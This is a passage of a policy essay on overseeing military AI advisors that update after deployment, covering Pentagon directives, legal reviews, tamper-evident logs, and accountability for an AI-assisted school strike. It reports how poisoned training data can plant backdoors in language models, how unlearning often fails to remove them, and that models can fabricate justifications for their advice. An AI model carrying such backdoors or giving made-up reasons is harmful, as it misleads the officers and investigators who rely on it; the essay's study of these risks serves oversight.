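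The demands for fast updates and for testing before use conflict in practice, but a programme has to meet both. If engineers could change a weapon in an hour but needed six months to test it, the weapon would either stay wrong for six months or go back into use untested. The programme therefore has to speed up its testing as well as its programming, for example by preparing regression tests before it needs them.

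The directive also handles gradual change better than most rules. A modified autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those of the weapon that senior officials approved. A series of small updates can therefore require a new review even if no single update would. However, nobody has defined "substantially" in numbers, and the Deputy Secretary can waive the review if there is an urgent military need.

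#### The gap for advisors

None of this applies to systems that aren't weapons. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, that this exemption rests on a flawed presumption. Policymakers have given decision-support systems little attention, they say, because a human still decides whether to use force. But a system that ranks targets shapes that decision before it reaches the human, and an officer short of time can't easily verify the ranking. The memo recommends that the directive cover such systems, with a named person accountable for each engagement, a careful human review of every AI-generated target, and mandatory legal reviews.

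Their argument is convincing for advisors that recommend targets. It is weaker for a system that forecasts fuel use, because the directive's procedures would take up testers' time and protect few people. Whether the directive covers an advisor may also depend on how the advisor is built. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapons that point out potential targets to an operator or rank targets already selected, so an advisor inside a weapon's own fire-control system would probably be covered. The same software at a headquarters might not be. If the air-base advisor counted as part of a weapon whose operator chooses every target, the directive's testing rules would apply but the senior review would not.

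The testing manual also narrows the gap left by the directive, since it covers advisors that aren't weapons. But Rosen and Anderson-Samways are most concerned about advisors built on the most capable general-purpose models, which are mostly generative. A language model at a headquarters may therefore fall outside the directive because it isn't a weapon and outside the manual because it is generative. The Pentagon's general testing rules still apply, but the detailed requirements on drift, versions and retesting do not.

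#### Revisions in 2026

A White House memorandum dated 5 June 2026 ordered a new version of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met that deadline, so parts of the 2023 text may no longer apply. The memorandum also requires a yearly review "to account for the rapidly evolving capabilities of AI systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

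Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after the order. He feared that a rapid revision would compress testing, and asked what would reduce the risk if it did. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) was more hopeful about the revision and recommended using it to settle how to classify AI that proposes courses of action, which the current definitions leave unclear.

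More recently, on 28 September, Hegseth signed a memo to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which bears directly on air base defense. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Officials must also use test results from other parts of the department, and should issue interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Hegseth has since issued a corrected copy, as Vincent reported in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (2026), so some details may have changed.

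The ban on repeated reviews is sensible for a gun or a jammer that stays the same. It is harder to apply to a retrained network, because nobody can tell whether retraining has created new risk without testing the result. A quick set of regression tests could identify which updates need a full review. Sharing test results is also harder, because if one base has retrained its network since the tests, another base can't rely on them, even though both systems have the same name. Time-limited approvals suit updated models well, because an approval that lapses after three months forces someone to check again whether the tests still match the enemy.

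### International commitments and legal reviews

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, has one sentence on models that learn after deployment. Under it, states should check, "through processes such as monitoring", that continual updating hasn't weakened a system's critical safety features. The declaration covers decision-support models as well as weapons, since its description of AI includes systems that generate recommendations.

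The declaration's wording is close to that of Directive 3000.09, but the directive requires tests of each change, while the declaration only gives monitoring as an example. Monitoring detects a degraded safety feature after the update is in use. The declaration separately asks for rigorous testing throughout a system's life, so a state that took it seriously would both test and monitor. But the declaration isn't legally binding, and it doesn't explain what counts as a critical safety feature of an advisor. For the air base, the obvious candidates are the correct labelling of friendly aircraft and the threshold for warnings.

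Britain's main rules are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. They apply to AI throughout the ministry's work, without the American split between weapons and advisory systems. They require teams to manage safety, legal and ethical risks over a system's whole life, and they make senior officers responsible for AI in their organisations. The people running each project still largely decide how much testing an update needs.

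Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the protocol to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support model counts as a means or method of warfare. If it doesn't, Article 36 doesn't require a review of the original model or its updates.

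States traditionally review a weapon once, shortly before they adopt it. This works better for a rifle than for a model that changes. *Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025), a paper for the Asser Institute in The Hague, discusses the worry that online updating could invalidate a legal review as soon as the system is in use. Kwik thinks people often overstate this, because changing individual weights doesn't fundamentally alter how a model behaves, but he accepts the underlying concern. Britain reviews a system again when its use or capability changes, and Australia does so when a system is modified. These rules are much harder to apply to gradual changes across thousands of weights, because it is unclear when such changes amount to a modification.

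More originally, Kwik argues that a review can go out of date even if the model does not change. In one of his invented cases, a language model helps officers analyse targets. Officers under pressure write urgent prompts, and the model responds by favouring speed over accuracy. After a month, an outside report reveals that many approved targets were civilians. The model always had this flaw, and neither testers nor officers could reasonably have known about it. A rule that requires a new review only after a modification would not require one in this case. Belgium's rule would work better because it requires a weapon to be reviewed again when relevant new information appears.

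Kwik proposes that states treat every legal approval as provisional, collect evidence from use without waiting for complaints, and revise the approval when they learn something important. He doesn't claim that current law requires this. He admits that a new review would probably take longer than the month in his example, so units in the field need a faster method. One platoon may dismiss a strange mistake as an accident, but a headquarters that receives the same report from five platoons can see a pattern and restrict the system within days.

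Kwik points out a weakness in his own proposal. Armed forces already have doctrine on learning from past operations, and they often neglect it. In his example, the officers were too busy with new attacks to check the old ones, and the same pressure had caused the urgent prompts. An advisor that required long reports from them would probably get short or careless ones. It would help more if the software logged every input and output automatically and a separate team examined them.

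Lawyers can't study every weekly update. The counter-drone memo gives them 10 days for a weapon review once they have the necessary information, so a base that retrains its model weekly could have the next version ready before they finish reviewing the last. Lawyers could instead attach conditions to an approval, such as permitted types of target, and state which test results would reopen the review. Engineers could then release routine versions within those conditions.

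### Medicine and aviation

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar arrangement for medical devices. The maker of an AI-enabled device can submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can release those changes without applying again, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the arrangement a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA published its final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

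A plan for the air base might allow monthly retraining to recognise new types of drone. It would specify which data the engineers may use, how many independent tests a new version must pass and how many errors it may make on cases the previous version got right. It would not cover changes to the warning threshold or anything else the retraining shouldn't affect. Reviewers would do most of their thinking once, without time pressure, and engineers would know in advance what they had to show.

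The comparison has limits, though. A scanner's maker can often predict what will change, such as the camera model or the patient group, and tumours don't adapt to evade the software, but an enemy will try to do something the plan didn't foresee. Hospitals can usually establish eventually whether a patient was ill, while an army may never learn what happened to a target. The FDA is also independent of the company that wants the update, whereas a defence ministry is both the approver and the customer. A change plan would therefore work better for routine updates, such as winter pictures or a new sensor, than for sudden changes by the enemy, when an update is most urgent.

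Aviation regulators are more cautious. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning (second issue, March 2024) covers models that finish learning before approval and stay frozen in service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety (July 2024) also separates these from systems that keep learning in use, which it treats as the harder case. An airline's software can still improve, but each improvement is a change to an approved design. Regulators already classify such changes as minor or major, and a manufacturer with the right authorisation can approve many minor ones itself.

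Aviation sets a demanding standard because an airliner failure can kill hundreds of people. Its regulators lose little by waiting, since the laws of flight stay the same for decades. An air base facing new drones suffers losses every night, so a rule as strict as aviation's could lead to deaths by delaying updates. But the aviation approach shows that periodic retraining fits into existing safety rules much more easily than online updating does.

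### Who does the testing?

Applying these rules takes staff time. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had issued the testing manual five months earlier. The office went from 94 staff to 46 and lost its contractor support, which he expected to save more than $300 million a year. The cut leaves fewer people to notice when a programme's triggers are too weak. It doesn't halve the number of tests the military can do, because the office oversees tests more than it runs them, and the Army, Navy and Air Force have their own test agencies.

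Demand for testing is also growing. If 50 programmes each released a new version every month (an invented figure), there would be 600 versions a year to test, or about 13 for each person left in the office. The Pentagon's aim of fielding new commercial models within 30 days would add to that number. Under the Department of Defense's manual, testers should automate as much as possible. This helps with regression tests, because a computer can run thousands of them overnight. It helps much less with finding out whether an object over the airfield last Tuesday was a drone or a friendly aircraft, which testers need to know before they can check the model's answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways recommend increasing funding for testing AI that contributes to decisions on the use of force now, rather than waiting for a standard assessment framework that Congress has ordered.

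Until the funding arrives, a programme can release updates only as often as it can afford to test them. A team that can confirm 300 new cases a month can support one release a month with an upper bound of about 1 per cent on the error rate. If it released weekly with the same staff, each version would get about 75 cases, and the bound would rise to about 4 per cent.

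## Can anyone later establish why the system gave its advice?

Even a well-tested version will sometimes give bad advice, and updates may have replaced that version by the time anyone investigates. Suppose a targeting advisor at a brigade headquarters scores buildings on how likely the enemy is to be launching drones from them, and recommends a strike on any that score above 0.80 (the numbers are invented). One night it scores a barn at 0.83, and an officer approves the strike, which kills a family sheltering inside. By the time investigators arrive three weeks later, the advisor has updated every night, and its latest version scores the barn at 0.64, below the threshold for recommending a strike.

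The lower score might mean that the updates have corrected a fault, or only that the model has since trained on reports of the strike itself. Either way, the investigators need to recreate the advice the system gave that night, and what they can't establish depends on which records are missing.

| Record | What investigators can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Model version | Run the model that gave the advice |
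| Inputs | Tell whether the model misread a good picture or had a bad one |
| Retrieved records | Tell whether a false note produced the advice |
| Settings | Know whether 0.83 was enough for a recommendation that night |
| Random seeds | Get the same answer from a model that answers partly by chance |
| Earlier updates | Trace the score to the data that raised it |
| What the officer saw | Judge whether the officer acted reasonably |

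The seed is the number from which software generates its random choices. It matters most for language models, which usually pick each word partly at random. Without the seed, investigators could still ask the restored model the same question 1,000 times. If it recommended the strike 300 times, they would know that the advice was not a rare output, but not which version of the argument the officer had read. Saving the original answer preserves that argument more reliably than saving the seed.

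The strike on a school in Minab shows why it matters what the officer saw on screen. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit the elementary school and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained repeated warnings to recheck the old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". If this is right, a log of the recommended coordinates would omit one of the most important facts, that the platform had displayed warnings. Investigators would also need to know what the warnings looked like and who dismissed them.

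According to Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, Palantir built new tools after the strike to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. Anyone who entered the Minab target today might get a warning that the officers in February did not. None of these reports suggests that a model had learned something false from field data, so Minab involved old data and later software changes rather than bad updating.

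### Thirty copies of one advisor

If an army has 30 field copies of an advisory model and each updates daily for 90 days, it can end up with 2,700 versions, compared with three if it issued one shared release a month.

Copies that lose contact may also give different advice. Suppose jamming cuts the link between two air bases for ten days, and both advisors start with the Beta(8, 2) prior for an interceptor's hit probability. The first base records 17 hits and 3 misses, which give Beta(25, 5), an estimate of 0.83, and a recommendation of two interceptors per drone. The second base records the 9 hits and 11 misses of the earlier example, which give Beta(17, 13), an estimate of 0.57, and a recommendation of three. Because both copies have the same product name and release number, an investigator could test the wrong one and get a different recommendation from the one the base received.

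When the link returns, the software can combine the reports by adding both bases' hits and misses to the developers' original prior. This gives Beta(34, 16), an estimate of 0.68, which is just low enough for the software to recommend three interceptors. If it added the two finished estimates instead, it would count the prior twice. It would then get Beta(42, 18), an estimate of 0.70, and recommend two. Nobody could spot this error from the final estimate, but it would be obvious in a log that kept the prior and each base's reports separate.

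Neural networks have no such counts to add. Engineers can sometimes average the weights of two similar copies, or retrain one network on both sets of data. But the combined version gave no advice during the ten days, so the army has to keep the two old copies as well.

### Records that outsiders can trust

Lineage is the record of which data, code, settings and approvals produced a given version of a model. If each entry also names the previous version, investigators can trace the model back to the one the developers delivered. The Department of Defense already asks for some of this in its testing manual, including "model cards" and "data cards", short documents that describe a model's performance and limits and the origins of its data. It also tells testers to help shape contracts so that they can see the developer's training data, trained weights and training settings. Accident investigators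 would need the same access, which is much easier for an army to get before it signs the contract.

The Pentagon's checklist for responsible AI, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, has teams record lessons learned and near misses in shared repositories. These records could help another project avoid the same mistakes, but a summary of lessons isn't enough to rerun the advice about the barn. An automatic log of every input and output, which Kwik compares to an airliner's flight recorder, would come closer to making that possible.

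A unit that fears blame might edit its log. Software can make such edits detectable by calculating a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each entry. Changing even one character of an entry changes its hash. If each entry also includes the hash of the one before, an altered Monday entry will no longer match the hash stored in Tuesday's.

Someone who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, each field copy could send its latest hash every day to an outside body, such as an inspector general. A common type of hash is only 32 bytes, so a unit could send one over a radio link too poor to carry the model. Like the signature on a radar report, though, a matching hash shows only that nobody has changed the entry, not that it was true.

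### Rebuilding an old version

A base can save a snapshot of the model each week, log the updates in between, and rebuild any night's version by repeating the updates from the last snapshot, so it doesn't have to save the whole model after every update. For the hit probability, this only requires addition. For a neural network, it requires the same records in the same order and groups, with the same seeds, training settings and software. The hardware matters too, because computers round after each addition, and different hardware may add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total. Over thousands of updates, the differences can grow. An error of 0.001 might matter for a barn that scored 0.8003, though it wouldn't for one that scored 0.83.

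*Unlearning at Scale*, a preprint by Abdullah X (2025), shows that exact replay of training is possible. X trained existing language models on further text and logged 32 bytes of settings for each small batch, along with a list of its records. The replay exactly reproduced every parameter of a model with 2.8 billion parameters. The log was 0.04 per cent of the size of one 11-gigabyte snapshot. Replay took about 53 minutes, as long as the original training.

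Each run used a single graphics processor in a fixed software environment. X did not test training spread over several processors, which larger models need, and does not claim that replay would work on different hardware. An army that relied on replay would have to keep a working example of every type of computer it used for updates. The method also can't recover a model's history unless its engineers kept a log from the start.

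Keeping every version would be simpler for models of this size. At 11 gigabytes each, 2,700 versions take up about 30 terabytes, which fits on a few hard disks. Getting them out of the field is harder, but a unit could store its versions locally and hand over the disk when it rotates home. Replay would save far more space with the largest language models, but exact replay is unproven for them.

### Reproducing advice and explaining it

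If the investigators restore the right version and it again gives the barn 0.83, they know what the advisor calculated, but not why. They can learn more by changing one thing at a time and running it again.

Removing one input at a time to see whether the advice changes can mislead investigators if two pieces of evidence overlap. Suppose the system had retrieved two reports of trucks near a barn. Without either one, its score falls to 0.81, still enough for a recommendation. Without both, it falls to 0.55, which is too low. An investigator who removed only one report at a time would conclude that neither had made a difference to the recommendation. Investigators can test every combination of a few inputs, but 20 inputs have more than a million combinations, so they have to choose which to test.

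Asking a language model for its reasons can't establish why it gave its advice, because such models can fabricate justifications, as CSET warns. This matters in targeting because, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the Claude model inside Palantir's Maven system ranks targets and drafts a legal justification for each strike. The draft is good evidence of what an officer read before approving a strike, but not of why the model ranked the target highly.

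### Removing the effect of bad data

Suppose the investigators discover that a data supplier had labelled 40 ordinary farm buildings as launch sites. Deleting those records from the database doesn't change the weights of a model already trained on them. If the model only estimated a hit probability, an analyst could subtract the bad reports. Removing three false misses, for example, would change Beta(17, 13) to Beta(17, 10) and raise the estimate from 0.57 to 0.63. In a neural network, a record has no separate contribution to subtract, because its effect depended on the weights produced by earlier records.

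As with the false forum post, the surest remedy is to retrain from a version that predates the bad data. How much training must be repeated depends on when the bad records arrived. If all 40 arrived in one batch on day 80 of 90 and the base had daily snapshots, it would repeat only 11 days of training. Removing scattered records takes much more retraining. X calculates that with m bad records at random points, the expected share of the training to repeat is about m/(m + 1), which is half for a single record and 98 per cent for 40.

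Engineers can reduce the amount of retraining by splitting the data among several networks and combining their outputs by vote. They then need to retrain only the networks that were trained on a bad record. This works well for a single record, but with ten networks and 20 bad records spread at random, about nine of the ten would need retraining.

Even perfect retraining without the 40 false labels leaves some of the damage. While the advisor was giving farm buildings high scores, the staff probably sent surveillance drones to farms. The records from those flights are accurate, so they stay in the training data, which still lacks information about everywhere else because the drones went to farms.

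Machine unlearning tries to remove a record's influence without full retraining. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) describes a version with a mathematical guarantee. The software keeps a running limit on how far each record could have moved the weights. To remove a record, it adds enough random noise to hide an influence of that size, so the model loses accuracy only when somebody requests a deletion. But the proof assumes that a training step never magnifies the difference between two sets of weights, and training a deep network doesn't generally meet that condition.

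Unlearning methods that use less computation but come without a guarantee have done poorly against poisoned data. *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (Pawelczyk et al., 2025) concludes that these methods are not yet "ready for prime time" and offer little benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack. In one test on an image classifier, a method preserved the model's accuracy with 2,500 poisoned pictures but not with 5,000.

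Even retraining fails if investigators find only some of the bad data. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* describes experiments in which 1 per cent of the training data had been manipulated. Retraining without 80 per cent of the manipulated records didn't remove the harm. Souly and colleagues' experiments on language models suggest a reason. If an enemy planted 1,250 poisoned documents and investigators found 80 per cent of them, the remaining 250 would be enough for a backdoor like the one in that study.

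Here unlearning may do better than retraining. A method called selective synaptic dampening, which weakens the weights most closely tied to known bad examples, removed one kind of backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10 per cent of the manipulated data. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) refined the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68 to 1.41 per cent. Both results concern backdoors with a distinctive trigger. Mislabelled barns and staged decoys have no such trigger, so the method might be much less effective against them.

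The army should apply any remedy to a copy. If engineers overwrite the faulty version or destroy the false records, the advisor may improve, but investigators will lose their evidence.

### Who is responsible?

Suppose the investigators rebuild the advisor step by step. The developer's original model gives the barn a score of 0.70. The supplier's false labels on farms add 0.06 and the brigade's nightly updates add 0.07, for a total of 0.83. A week earlier, the commander had also lowered the threshold for a recommendation from 0.85 to 0.80. With correct labels the score would have been 0.77, and without the nightly updates it would have been 0.76, both below the new threshold. At the old threshold, a score of 0.83 would not have produced a recommendation. Because the recommendation depended on all three changes, it makes little sense to give each party a percentage of the blame.

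Such numbers are also less exact than they look. X removed the same records from a small model in different ways, such as leaving gaps in the training sequence or closing them, and got different weights. If one rebuilt model gave the barn 0.77 and another gave it 0.81, lawyers for the supplier and the commander could each choose the figure that helped their side. Investigators should therefore rebuild the model several times and report the range.

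Responsibility depends largely on what each party knew and had a duty to check. The developer should have disclosed known weaknesses, the supplier should have checked its labels, the brigade should have tested its updates, and the commander needed a reason for lowering the threshold. A lineage record with names and test results can show which of them met these duties.

The Minab strike shows what happens when nobody has settled those duties in advance. An intelligence analyst reportedly noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, officials told Bloomberg. Palantir said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying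 intelligence deficiencies". The staff and Palantir could both have been sincere, in which case nobody was responsible for checking whether the intelligence was outdated.

Former officials quoted in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people who had left the data out of date. This is compatible with the investigators' reported finding of too much reliance on AI, since trusting software to catch old data is also a human decision.

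The law of war judges commanders on the information reasonably available to them at the time. Kwik adds that if a commander didn't know of a risk, a court can't find the guilty intent that criminal liability requires. This is fair to individuals, but it gives an organisation some reason not to look too closely for errors, because a commander who has received reports of wrongly chosen targets will find it hard to defend continuing to use the system. An army can counter this by making a named person responsible for the records and treating missing records as a failure in itself. CSET recommends a responsible-AI officer in each unit to document system flaws and user mistakes and report incidents to a higher authority.

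Records also help only people who are allowed to read them. By mid-October 2026, the Pentagon's report on Minab had been nearly complete for several months, but senior officials intended to hold it until at least after the November elections, according to unnamed sources cited in The Straits Times. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the armed services committee the final report within 30 days of completing it.

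### Do human staffs keep better records?

A commander might reply that human staffs also revise their judgement all the time, and nobody can restore a colonel's mind to its state three weeks ago. Human decisions are indeed hard to investigate. On 1 March, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, about 20 minutes after loudspeakers had announced the all-clear. The Army's report of nearly 400 pages concludes that its leaders made "every effort" to prevent casualties, but some of the soldiers' sworn statements in it describe shortcomings and worries about the port's security, according to The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026). Nine months after the attack, the people involved still disagreed about whether commanders had ignored warnings.

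It would be unreasonable to reject a decision-support model because investigators can't fully explain its advice. They often can't fully explain an officer's advice either, and software records can sometimes correct human memory. In 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. Crew members remembered the aircraft descending towards them, but recordings from the ship's Aegis combat system showed that it had been climbing.

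The reply is a much weaker excuse for not keeping old versions. Investigators can question people, as they did with service members involved in the Minab strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. An officer who has changed her mind can usually remember her earlier view, and her colleagues can correct her if she remembers it wrongly. Once an update overwrites a model's weights, investigators can test the old version only if someone saved it. Recording every step of an officer's reasoning would also take hours of the officer's time, while recording the advisor's inputs and weights mostly takes disk space. A bad update can also reach 30 headquarters overnight, whereas one officer's change of mind affects only one.

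The commander's reply is stronger for a small unit near the front, where the enemy might capture the computer and use a full log to identify the unit's sources. Such a unit could run a frozen version of the model between visits to its base. The base would already have a copy, so the unit would need to store only the model's inputs, settings and answers in encrypted form until it returned.

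## Which assumptions may the advisor revise without asking?

Human staffs revise their assumptions throughout a campaign, and armies have long had rules about who may change which ones. Nobody wrote these rules for software, but they are a sensible starting point for deciding what the advisor may revise without asking.

### How human staffs do it

US joint doctrine has long defined an assumption as something planners treat as true without proof because they can't continue planning otherwise. A plan to reinforce an ally might assume that a neighbouring country will open its airspace. The staff record the assumption, try to find out whether it is true, and replace it with a fact once the neighbour answers. If the answer is no, they switch to a prepared alternative or bring the commander a new plan. The current edition of the main publication on the subject, *Joint Planning* (JP 5-0), dates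 from 1 July 2025, according to the Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026).

The college's course ends with an exercise that follows the usual division of work between staff and commander. Students run their plan in a simulation for two days, then report what happened and recommend changes to their instructor, who plays the air commander. The staff may believe whatever the evidence supports, but the commander decides whether to change the plan. Doctrine doesn't override his decision either, because since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described doctrine as official advice and the commander's judgement as "paramount in all situations".

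*Military Assessment Overview*, an online course text, quotes JP 5-0's definition of assessment as a continuous process, along with earlier guidance from the Joint Chiefs. Under that guidance, the commander first asks whether the overall approach still works. If it doesn't, there is no reason to examine the activities that support it. An advisor could easily start with the details instead, and revise a hundred small numbers very well every night inside a plan that has already failed, as a model in Coastal Command's headquarters might have done in 1941.

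Approval also takes longer when more people rely on what is changing. A staff can replace an assumption in its own plan in an afternoon. Every staff uses doctrine, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025) sets a 100-day process for changes to it and a 300-day process for revisions.

The staff's rules for revising planning assumptions carry over only partly to software. A staff's assumptions fit on a page or two that anyone can read, but a recognition network has no readable list of its assumptions. An army can therefore apply the rules only to assumptions that somebody has taken out of the network and named, such as a hit probability, a fuel rate or a threshold. For everything else, it can only approve or reject whole versions of the network.

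### Three answers for software

Some people want models to stay frozen in the field and change only through full approval. The best-known argument for this is the ICRC's concern about systems that learn by themselves. Under the law of war, a person has to judge whether an attack is lawful, and that requires a reasonable idea of what the system will do. Kwik cites the ICRC for the worry that unexpected behaviour could make this judgement obsolete straight after activation, and for the view that the main benefit of freezing a system is that it becomes easier to test and predict. In 2021 the ICRC urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons.

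The ICRC was writing mainly about weapons, and an advisor leaves a person between the software and the attack. But Kwik thinks the uncertainty matters just as much for decision-support systems, with good reason, because an officer who has learned when to distrust an advisor can't rely on that knowledge if the advisor changes every night. Supporters of freezing can also answer the complaint that approval is slow by pointing to the US Navy's mine-hunting models, which are now updated in days, with each update still a separate, tested version.

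Others would approve limits in advance and let the model change freely within them. The clearest official example is the FDA's change control plans for medical devices, which allow routine improvements to proceed without waiting behind difficult ones. The performance standards in Goodman and colleagues' framework for the US Navy serve a similar purpose.

The case for continuous learning starts with places where nobody is available to approve changes. *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* describes robots in mine shafts, disaster sites and battlefields, often out of contact for a whole mission. They meet new conditions from the first day. A robot that learned a route on grass reaches dense weeds, or a familiar load is heavier than before. The developers argue that a frozen model gets worse in these conditions and that retraining in a laboratory is too slow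 or impossible. Kwik, who does not favor unchecked learning, accepts that continuous learning may be invaluable for many military uses. His example is spam filters, which have to keep adapting because spammers do.

The robots' developers still limit what can change. New skills may only extend families of skills that the robot already has. So their design also depends on a limit that people set before deployment, but no one approves each change.

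Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026), in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*, argue for "co-learning", a human-centred form of continuous learning in which people give a model feedback and the model's explanations help them understand when to rely on it. A European research project is developing the idea for operating critical infrastructure networks. In the paper's invented military example, a sergeant leads a team that must identify and recover an isolated soldier under extreme time pressure. The team has trained with its advisor in a special facility, where cameras and trackers recorded the exercises. Engineers later used the recordings to fine-tune the model so that it points out things the sergeant tends to miss. She has also learned when the model tends to be wrong.

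This would be an advantage that a distant company can't offer if it updates one model for every army at once. But Stadelmann and colleagues call their wider proposal for separate, team-owned assistants speculative and report no trial of it. They also want no central unit to be able to override a team's assistant, to prevent remote control of soldiers, but that rule would stop a headquarters from withdrawing a bad update. If the sergeant is wounded, her replacement would get an advisor that compensates for the sergeant's weaknesses.

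In the sergeant's case, the learning also happens between missions, through periodic retraining on recorded exercises. An army could adopt this part of the proposal without letting any model change its own weights in the field.

### What they disagree about

Much of the disagreement is about how fast the enemy adapts compared with how fast approval works. Suppose the probability that one of the air base's interceptors hits its target has fallen to 0.4, 12 drones come every night, and the base has plenty of interceptors. While the base waits for approval to fire five interceptors at each drone instead of two, about 3.4 more drones get through each night. A 30-day approval therefore lets through about 100 extra drones, and a three-day approval about 10. The same delay does almost no harm for a model that estimates how much weight a bridge can bear.

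People also mean different things when they call an error reversible. Engineers can restore an old setting in minutes, but they can't recover the interceptors that the base fired under the wrong setting or undo a strike on the wrong house. The ability to roll back therefore makes automatic changes safe only where the harm builds slowly enough for someone to notice and stop it.

The hardest disagreement is over whether people setting limits in advance can anticipate what will matter. A seemingly cautious limit that keeps the hit probability between 0.3 and 0.9 wouldn't help with the jammer that defeats both interceptors at once, because the mistake there lies outside the hit probability. Kwik describes an invented case in which autonomous drones kill civilians because a traditional clothing pattern confuses the software. The testers had included local clothing in their tests but hadn't thought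 of the particular angle from which the pattern caused the error.

Limits work better if the software can recognise when it has left the conditions they were meant for, which is also difficult. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, a learned model produces an answer for every input, even one far from any example it has seen, and the answer may not show the difference. The field-adaptive robots compare each new situation with their stored skills, which helps with situations that look unusual, but not with an enemy that behaves normally in order to deceive.

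None of the three camps is right about every assumption, since the answers depend on what is being revised.

### Five assumptions, five answers

The table sorts five assumptions by how soon anyone learns the truth, what a mistake costs, and whether there is a truth to learn.

| Assumption | When staff learn the truth | Cost of a mistake | Fact or choice | What the advisor may change alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
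| Fuel consumption | Within days | Stranded vehicles or needless convoys | Fact | The rate, within a range |
| Interceptor success | Hours or days, with some false reports | Drones get through or stock runs out | Fact | The rate, if the advice becomes more cautious and stock allows |
| Enemy's intentions | Late or never | Possibly a lost brigade | Fact, but the enemy hides it | Only the probabilities it displays |
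| Threshold for flagging a person as a target | Late or never | A dead civilian or a missed attacker | Choice | Nothing |
| Rules of engagement | There is nothing to observe | Unlawful killing or a wider war | Choice | Nothing |

Fuel is the easiest case, but automatic revision can still go wrong. Suppose a unit needs 100,000 litres a day, the depot sends whatever the advisor forecasts, and a tenth of each delivery is lost on the way. The unit receives 90,000 litres and burns all of it. If the advisor treats this as the unit's need, it forecasts 90,000 next time, and 81,000 arrive. After five rounds the forecast is down to 59,000 litres, although the need hasn't changed. The advisor should lower its forecast only when the data come from days that ended with fuel left in the tanks. It would also help to limit automatic changes to a range, for example 20 per cent either side of the last figure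 that a logistics officer accepted. The forecast would then have stopped at 80,000 litres, and someone would have looked into the cause.

Firing too many interceptors usually does less harm than firing too few, so the advisor might add an interceptor per drone by itself but need an officer's agreement to remove one. There should also be a limit on how many it can add. A base with 240 interceptors facing 12 drones a night can last ten nights at two per drone, nearly seven at three and only four at five. Going to three is a technical adjustment, but the commander should decide whether to go to five, because the base would then run out of interceptors before the end of the week.

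Whether an enemy commander plans to attack is a question of fact, but data settle it slowly and sometimes wrongly. Before the war of October 1973, Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises, and Israeli intelligence mistook the last build-up for another exercise. A learning model could easily have made the same mistake. If it started with a Beta(1, 1) prior, which puts the chance of an attack after any build-up at 1 in 2, six build-ups without an attack would lower its estimate to 1 in 8 just before the seventh.

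*Military Assessment Overview* distinguishes surface uncertainty from deep uncertainty. Surface uncertainty comes from missing or imprecise facts, and more measurements reduce it. Deep uncertainty arises when people don't know how the system works, or when the actors in it adapt to what they see. Uncertainty about fuel consumption is mostly surface uncertainty, while uncertainty about intentions is mostly deep. For deep uncertainty, the course text quotes advice to build "multiple worldviews as possible explanations". An advisor could follow this by showing how well each explanation of the enemy's behaviour fits the reports and never deleting one without asking. It can lower the displayed probability of an attack from 20 to 12 per cent, but the commander decides whether the plan may now assume that no attack is coming.

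### Why data can't move a limit

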